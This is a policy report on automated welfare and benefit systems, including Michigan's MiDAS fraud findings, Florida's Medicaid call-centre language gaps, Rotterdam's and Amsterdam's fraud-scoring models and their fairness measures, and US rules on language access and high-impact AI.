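*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's own account, accurately describes this as a court throwing out the algorithm, but the judge's reason was the lack of public notice, not the quality of the formula. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state could not return to the old method because a federal official told it that nurses could not set hours at their own discretion. Arkansas adopted a new rule instead, and the judge lifted the ban, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

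Changing the formula did not fix the appeals process. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that, under the system Arkansas introduced in 2019, the state removed one disabled person from the programme and cut the care of two others by roughly 30%. All three appealed at once and asked to keep their care in the meantime, as the law allowed, but the state made the cuts anyway. Over several months, the three skipped meals, fell and missed medical treatment. Legal Aid had warned the state about this failure at least 18 times since 2016.

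The 2023 settlement paid $460,000, including legal costs, and required the state to change its notices, train staff and give people more time to appeal while keeping their benefits. Those changes cover about 11,000 people. Home-care formulas remain in dispute elsewhere. In Nebraska, a disabled man has sued over a new assessment system. According to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, the system uses an algorithm to cut care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

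### Michigan: how the software found fraud

While Arkansas's formula reduced people's care, Michigan's software accused people of a crime and took money they already had. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). A consulting firm also recommended automation because employees were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020).

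MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and flagged differences, whereas a scoring model in Rotterdam predicted who was likely to commit fraud. Some of the differences MiDAS flagged came from its own arithmetic. Employers report wages by quarter, and if an employer did not list the pay for each week, the software divided the total equally among the 13 weeks.

Suppose a cook earned $700 a week for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would spread the $4,200 her employer reported over the whole quarter, at about $323 a week, so she would appear to have earned money in the seven weeks when she truthfully reported no work.

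The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Three led to a finding of fraud even if she had denied intending to mislead: that she needed the money, that someone else had reported for her, or that someone else had filed her claim.

Two of those answers would have put people with limited English or a disability at particular risk, because they often rely on a relative to complete forms. A claimant whose daughter filled in her reports could have received a fraud penalty for answering truthfully. The state's later review did not break down its results by language or disability, so it is unclear how often this happened.

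### Notices, deadlines and penalties

Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to return the questionnaire, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded intentional fraud. A federal review found that most of the fraud cases it examined had arisen this way.

Many claimants probably never saw the questions. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had stopped receiving benefits long before. It posted questionnaires in their online accounts and sent a generic email that asked them to check for correspondence but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. For those who used paper, it mailed letters to the last address on file, even after the post office had returned earlier ones.

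The notices that followed were confusing even for people who received them. One gave the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid, and another stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. They had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not explain that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

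On top of repayment, the agency charged a penalty of twice the supposed overpayment, or four times for debts of $500 or more, plus interest of 1% a month. It told one woman to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant didn't pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Appealing on time did not necessarily prevent this. Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not accept until September that he had been eligible all along, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline because the agency had written to an online account he no longer used. It took his tax refunds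 too, and at first rejected his appeal as late. Both men eventually got their money back.

### What Michigan's review found

Published accounts give different numbers of false accusations because the state reviewed the cases in stages. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). The figure of more than 20,000 falsely accused claimants that Magesh and colleagues cite probably comes from this first review.

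The state later reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency had handled the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
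| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. Some people had more than one case, and the state later said that nearly 40,000 people had received refunds. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) combines the refund figure with the 93% error rate, but that rate applies only to the first batch.

The difference between the first two rows suggests that investigators prevented some false findings, although the cases they received may also have been stronger. The state still reversed 44% of the findings in cases it had referred to an investigator. The court ruling helps explain why. Employees could make the decision themselves, but they used the same sequence of yes-or-no rules as the software, so they could not judge whether a claimant meant to deceive anyone.

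According to the state, most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefit, but the penalties depended on intent, which the software could not establish. In the rest of the reversed cases, the agency found that the claimants had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

Few people used their right to appeal. The agency resolved 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions, of all types, that people appealed. The low number of appeals was therefore not a sign that the agency's decisions were accurate.

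### Ten years to a settlement

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants sued. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to halt collection until staff reviewed each case, and the governor signed a law prohibiting fraud findings without human involvement (Associated Press, 2017). The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017).

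Refunds came to $20.8 million, an average of about $520 a person. The state had trouble returning the money for the same reason that the notices had failed. In 2019 it was still asking the public to help find about 500 people who were owed refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

A refund did not cover the consequences of losing the money. Earlier in the federal case, one woman alleged that she had been evicted and another that she had filed for bankruptcy, though the court later noted that the first woman's testimony about when she learned of the accusation was inconsistent. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for such harm. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Michigan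 Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date.

### Medicaid renewals in Florida

During the COVID-19 pandemic, states kept most people enrolled in Medicaid without the usual checks. They resumed renewals in the spring of 2023, and Florida was among the first 17 to do so. From April to December 2023, the number of Floridians with Medicaid fell by 911,000, or 17%, according to UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation. This net decline includes people who no longer qualified.

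WUSF (2023) reported that about 55% of the people Florida had dropped by August lost coverage for procedural reasons. The state had not finished checking whether these people were still eligible, and only some of them would have qualified. Axios' *Advocacy groups file civil rights complaint against Florida over Medicaid terminations* (2023) therefore goes too far in describing half of those dropped as still eligible.

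People in Florida who could not understand a renewal letter could phone the state, but about 48% of calls for help with renewals ended without an answer, according to Florida Policy Institute figures cited by WUSF. Florida had the highest share of abandoned calls among the 17 states. According to the civil rights complaint, the website did not work on smartphones, so not everyone could use it instead.

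UnidosUS tested whether Florida's call center worked as well in Spanish as in English. Its staff posed as ordinary callers, chose a language from the automated menu and timed how long it took to reach a person. They made 40 calls for *Long and Discriminatory Delays at Florida's Call Center* (2023) and repeated the test in January 2024 for *Follow-Up* (2024). The third and largest round, with 348 calls, appears in *One year later*.

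| Period | Average wait, English | Average wait, Spanish | Disconnected, English | Disconnected, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 36 min | nearly 2 h 30 min | 10% | 30% |
| January 2024 | 1 h 6 min | 47 min | 80% | 82% |
| September 2024–February 2025 | 13 min | 54 min | 5% | 45% |

The waiting times cover only callers who reached a person. In the first round, the difference in disconnected calls could easily be due to chance, because if UnidosUS split the 40 calls evenly, two English calls and six Spanish ones were cut off. The difference in waiting times is more convincing, because the average Spanish caller waited almost three times as long as the English caller who waited longest.

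In January 2024 almost no one got through, and the Spanish speakers who did waited less than the English speakers. Anyone who tested the line only that month would have concluded that Spanish speakers were at no disadvantage. The latest round of tests found the widest gap in disconnections, far too large to be chance in a sample of that size. At those rates, a Spanish speaker would need nearly two calls on average to reach a person, while an English speaker would almost always succeed on the first. One Spanish call lasted 2 hours 14 minutes before the line cut it off, according to UnidosUS (2025).

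Speech recognition is an unlikely cause, because callers had already chosen their language from the menu. A shortage of Spanish-speaking staff is more plausible, though the calls cannot confirm it. A voice agent that understood Spanish well might have helped these callers.

The test calls also do not show how many Spanish speakers lost Medicaid as a result. Some may have renewed by post, found help at a clinic or kept calling. To measure the effect, Florida would need to compare procedural terminations by preferred language and check how many of the people terminated in each group were still eligible. The Illinois study of Medicaid renewals comes closer because it measured lost coverage. Together, the study and the test calls make it likely that language barriers caused some eligible people to lose Medicaid, but they do not show how many.

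### Stricter rules and more automation in 2027

In 2027, Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals, so more people will have to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption, and many will have to do so more often. Even if each renewal is no riskier than before, having more of them raises the chance of losing benefits. A 10% chance at each renewal becomes a 19% chance over two.

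Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, told Axios that states are giving some of this time-consuming work to AI instead of employees. A chatbot that explains a work requirement poses a different risk from software that assesses eligibility, such as Florida's planned SNAP check. Vendors' claims can be ambitious. Ho and colleagues describe a state that said its system had taught itself all of the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog of claims in a month.

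States' strongest argument is that they cannot hire enough people. During the pandemic, some unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their benefits. A slow decision can harm a household as much as a wrong one, and the new requirements could create similar delays. According to Ho and colleagues, federal rules add to the difficulty by reserving benefit decisions for civil servants while requiring states to outsource technology, and by leaving unclear where automation fits.

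De Liban, who now runs the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, told Axios that he sympathised with the wish for efficiency, but that states should either vet these tools properly or use simpler methods. Advocates also object that companies often treat the workings of their software as trade secrets. Someone the state has wrongly refused can then go months without compensation, even if she regains her eligibility.

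Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, suggested trying each tool in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This is sensible, but a sharp drop may be hard to interpret in 2027, since stricter rules will remove some people even if the software works correctly. Average figures could also miss a problem like the one in Arkansas, where the formula increased hours for nearly as many people as it cut. A small county may also have too few Vietnamese or Somali speakers for anyone to notice that the tool fails them. A state would learn more by counting the people in each language group who lose benefits over an unanswered request, and phoning a sample of them to find out whether they understood the request.

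## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The systems in Arkansas and Michigan applied rules that people had written, whereas a scoring model learns its rules from past cases. It can therefore treat weak language skills as a sign of fraud even if no official decided that it should. Dutch authorities have tried several such models. One led to a national scandal, and Amsterdam ended its own trial of another.

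### The childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. In 2013 it adopted a model that scored applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that people without it received higher scores. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. Its employees could not see why an application had scored highly.

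The authority could demand all the money back at once and label a parent a fraudster over a missing signature or a late payment. It also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of its fraud work, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

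It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and the harsh repayment rules would have hurt families however the tax authority had selected them. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority could have used less intrusive information. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to choose whom to check, but it corrected this two years later. The tax authority shut the model down in July 2020, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*,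 2021).

### How Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The city trained the model on data about 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The training data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category.

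The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language, such as how well someone spoke and wrote Dutch, and 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements. The model combined 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each tree led through up to nine yes-or-no questions to a number. For example, the first question might be whether the person is a woman, the next whether she has children, and the third how long she has lived at her address. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones.

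The city then ranked everyone by score. People in the top 10% risked an investigation, and the city selected about 1,000 a year on average. Investigators could demand bank statements or search a home. Small errors led to cuts, large repayments or the loss of the benefit.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, along with training data that officials had accidentally left inside a file of charts. To isolate the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone had poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other. People were 2.22 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group when their Dutch was listed as poor.

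Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which the journalists first published in WIRED, shows how this could affect one person. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th, on a list where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. The journalists changed his details step by step:

| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
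| Also shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Also has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

Language alone raised his score a third of the way to the threshold. How much each characteristic changes a score also depends on the person's other characteristics, because the decision trees combine them.

Women were also 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group when only gender changed. People with money problems were more than twice as likely as others to be in it. Being young raised scores the most, although the training data contained only 52people under 27, compared with the roughly 880 needed to match their share of recipients. Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, so the model did not give higher scores to speakers of every foreign language.

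Some variables made little sense. The model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. About half of the people in the data had the code "0" for their language, and the city did not know what the code meant.

### What the Rotterdam test could not settle

The journalists showed who scored higher, but they could not check whether those people broke the rules more often because the city withheld the results of its investigations. People with weak Dutch may well make more mistakes. Rotterdam said many violations came from the duty to report small changes in income or living situation, and that many recipients did not understand the reporting process. Even an accurate model could therefore have sent fraud investigators to people who mainly needed the rules explained.

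The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some violation in about 21% of cases. If the model raised that to about 32%, roughly two-thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly harsh, but fair as a judgement on whether to use the model.

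Rotterdam wrote code to check whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but never ran it. The city did run similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, and changed the variables four times while still using the model. The Pulitzer Center reports in a companion article that Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in Rotterdam also read and write poorly.

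### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, aiming to avoid such mistakes. The model scored new applications for welfare, not people already receiving it. Until then, a caseworker had decided which applications looked suspicious enough to investigate. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, and each could delay money an applicant needed. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

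Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could reveal someone's ethnic background. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature, so staff could see what raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether an investigation was justified, a second carried it out and a third made the decision.

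The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The data also overrepresented cases labeled "investigation-worthy". They made up more than half of the total, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Four ways to measure fairness

The city wanted the model to treat groups equally, but the answer depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports, which later audited Smart Check as well, published these figures for the original version:

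| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

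The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth, because its flags on them were more often wrong.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure can hide a difference in how the model treats honest people. The figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition of fairness exactly. Yet an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance.

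The measures conflict because the groups differ in how many applications are worth investigating. If *p* is that share, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × share of problem applications flagged

When *p* differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false discovery rate and the same chance of catching a real problem. A city that only adjusts an existing model will often narrow one gap but get a worse result on another measure, as Amsterdam did. Lighthouse Reports describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

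None of these measures can detect bias in the labels. If investigators judged foreigners' paperwork more strictly, some of the flags counted as correct were also mistakes.

### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

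The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy", the developers would count each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, giving both groups a weighted total of 50. They would adjust the remaining cases in each group in the opposite direction. Nationality is still not an input to the model, but the new weights make the model less likely to rely on features correlated with nationality.

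This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. The results Lighthouse Reports obtained cover only gender, age, nationality and parenthood, so they don't show how the model performed for people with poor Dutch or a disability.

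### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam used its Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real welfare applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing the right ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

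The city's evaluation was more favourable. A summary on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' initial selection, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Whether the model did better may depend on which earlier figures for caseworkers it is compared with.

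The city's caution about bias seems justified. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The actual numbers may have been larger or smaller, but a pilot of this size could neither prove nor rule out that the model was biased against women.

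A simpler explanation for the excess investigations is that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious. The city could have raised the threshold, though this would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

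### Was it a good trial or a bad idea?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw Smart Check as a scientific test of whether the idea worked, and wanted about 12 more months to improve it. There is a good case for this view, because Amsterdam published its plans, measured bias before using the model, and stopped after a few months, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years.

Amsterdam began consulting its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in late 2021. The council objected mainly to the model's purpose, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response but went ahead. Better bias results could not have met the council's main objection, because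 even a model that treated every group equally would have intruded on applicants' privacy.

The council's distrust does not seem unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might make the averages equal while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, unfairly. Such subgroups are harder to test because they contain fewer people. De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

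Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complained that stopping the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

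Berkers is right that the old process also needed correcting, but that does not show that Smart Check should have continued, because the pilot produced no clear evidence that it was fairer or more accurate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Developments since the pilot

In May 2024 Rotterdam's city council adopted a motion stating that algorithms had wrongly selected people and increased distrust of the government (Gemeenteraad Rotterdam's *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024)). The national tax authority had to give the data protection regulator a plan for testing its selection tools by December 2025, and the regulator responded in February 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026)). In June Amnesty International (2026) published a report on risk profiling,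 with arguments that lawyers and officials can use to contest such systems in the Netherlands, Denmark, France and elsewhere.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, told the journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Since July 2025, however, the city has used an algorithm to pick out requests for local tax relief that appear to qualify, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. This is closer to what de Zwart suggested, but it helps only people who have already applied.

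## Rules that require testing before use

Amsterdam tested its fraud model for bias voluntarily. American agencies work under several federal rules on language, discrimination and AI, but none of the four main ones requires an agency to measure how well a system works in each language. Two of the four apply only to federal agencies, while states run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. The rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

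| Rule | Who it applies to | Main requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | States and others that receive federal money | Do not intentionally discriminate by race, colour or national origin |
| Executive order on official English, with Justice Department guidance | Federal agencies | Consider offering services only in English where the law allows |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Health programmes, including Medicaid | Have a qualified translator review machine translations of critical text |
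| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Test and monitor AI that strongly affects people's rights or benefits |

### Title VI and unintended harm

Title VI (1964) does not mention language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court held that people need language help to have meaningful access to federally funded programmes, and that denying it could be discrimination by national origin. In 2000 President Clinton ordered every agency that funds states or other organisations to write guidance for them on serving people with limited English proficiency (LEP).

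For automated systems, it matters a lot whether a rule covers only intentional discrimination. A policy has a "disparate impact" if it harms one group more than others, even if nobody meant it to. An agency that buys a voice agent presumably wants it to understand every caller, so if the agent makes more errors with Vietnamese accents, that is a disparate impact rather than intentional discrimination.

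Federal departments no longer treat disparate impact as a violation of Title VI. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that standard from its regulations in December 2025. The USDA, which oversees SNAP, did so on June 17, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Ends Unintentional Discrimination Penalties Overnight* (2026). National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) reports that the Labor Department, which oversees unemployment insurance, did the same on July 2. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicaid, followed on July 23. Claimants cannot enforce the old standard themselves because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue under these regulations.

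HHS argues that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions based on race to avoid trouble with regulators. This objection applies more to some remedies than to others. Amsterdam reweighted past cases by nationality, which is close to what HHS objects to, but training speech software on local street names helps people with accents without sorting anyone by race.

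HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A state that knew for years that its phone line cut off far more Spanish calls than English ones might therefore have to explain itself. But this could discourage states from testing, because measuring a gap creates evidence against the state.

The old standard did not guarantee good service either. When UnidosUS found the problems with Spanish calls to Florida's Medicaid line, HHS could still act against disparate impact.

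### English as the official language

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Clinton's order. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on language access in April, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). In July it suspended lep.gov, the government's language access website.

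The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224*, the Attorney General's memo of July 14, 2025, encourages federal agencies to look for programmes they could run only in English, though they may keep other services they consider necessary. It also encourages them to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation but does not require them to test the software. Under the memo, mission-critical translations should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. If a translated notice gives the wrong deadline, the English deadline would presumably apply, so the claimant would bear the consequences of the agency's mistake.

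The department argues that language is not the same as national origin. It cites a 1983 federal appeals court ruling that the Constitution allows the government to give Social Security disability applicants forms and instructions only in English. The department accepts that an agency could use language as a cover for deliberate discrimination, and it acknowledges that some courts have found a closer link between language and national origin.

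The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argued that the order and the memo did not change states' obligations. This was correct about the order, but the memo also told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, and the 2026 rules then changed what those agencies enforce against states. HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* had based the duty to provide meaningful access partly on the department's regulation against discriminatory effects. Without that basis, a state that offers little help in other languages will probably be harder to challenge.

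On November 12, 2026, the Justice Department issued guidance that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English" (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The guidance came about ten months after the 180-day deadline set in the 2025 memo. The public can comment until January 11 (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

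In May 2026, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights advised Congress to consider putting Clinton's order into law and urged agencies to adopt quality controls for machine translation and AI. It also wanted agencies to record which languages people speak and read. Without those records, an agency cannot calculate an error rate for Somali speakers, for example, because it does not know which callers speak Somali.

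The order does not change disability law, and the memo acknowledges that agencies must still communicate effectively with disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. A caller with aphasia therefore has a stronger legal claim to an alternative to a voice agent than a caller who speaks only Vietnamese.

### Reviewing machine translation in health care

Section 1557 has the most specific rule on translation software. The current text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. Health programmes must take reasonable steps to give each person with LEP meaningful access, and the language help they provide must be free, accurate and timely. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

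- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A Medicaid renewal notice would meet the first condition. Section 1557 covers nearly every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2024), but not SNAP or unemployment offices. If a state uses machine translation for a Medicaid notice and a SNAP notice to the same family, the rule requires a translator to check the Medicaid notice but not the SNAP notice.

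The rule remains in force. A federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, and HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest still applied. The July change to Title VI concerned a separate set of regulations.

According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS argued for the review requirement by saying that every study it had examined found error rates too high for health care. Judging by the Seattle study of hospital instructions, that argument is much weaker for Spanish than for Somali. The rule requires the same review for both languages, so it may use up translators' time where they are least needed. But it also protects speakers of less common languages without requiring test data that an agency may not have.

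The rule is hard to apply to chatbots because a translator cannot check each reply while the user waits. If these replies count as machine translation, a Medicaid agency could not let its chatbot explain eligibility in Spanish unless a person checked each answer. If they do not count, some of the riskiest text goes unreviewed. Phone calls are clearer, because the agency must offer a qualified interpreter when a caller needs one. It presumably cannot leave a Vietnamese speaker with only a voice agent.

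MGMA, an association of more than 15,000 medical practices, told HHS in June 2025 that it supported language services but found the rule's provisions on them ambiguous.

### Federal tests for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era policy. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that several uses qualify, including processing benefit applications, rechecking eligibility, detecting fraud and setting penalties. Translation also qualifies if it is legally binding or directly informs a decision.

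Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency cannot see a vendor's code or data, it can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. A paired test in English and Vietnamese would fit these instructions well.

The agency must also write an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefits with the existing process and covers costs, data quality and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have access to a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate, and users must be able to give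 feedback.

None of these requirements mentions results broken down by language, dialect or disability. A good average result would therefore meet the testing requirement even if a voice agent failed most of the few Khmer speakers in the sample. The duty to consider civil rights might lead a careful agency to look beyond the average, but the memo does not specify how.

An agency can also avoid some of the requirements in three ways:

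- **Pilots.** A trial of limited size and length is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves it. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the usual practices where practicable.
- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year.
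- **Classification.** An official can decide in writing that a system on the presumed list is not high-impact after all.

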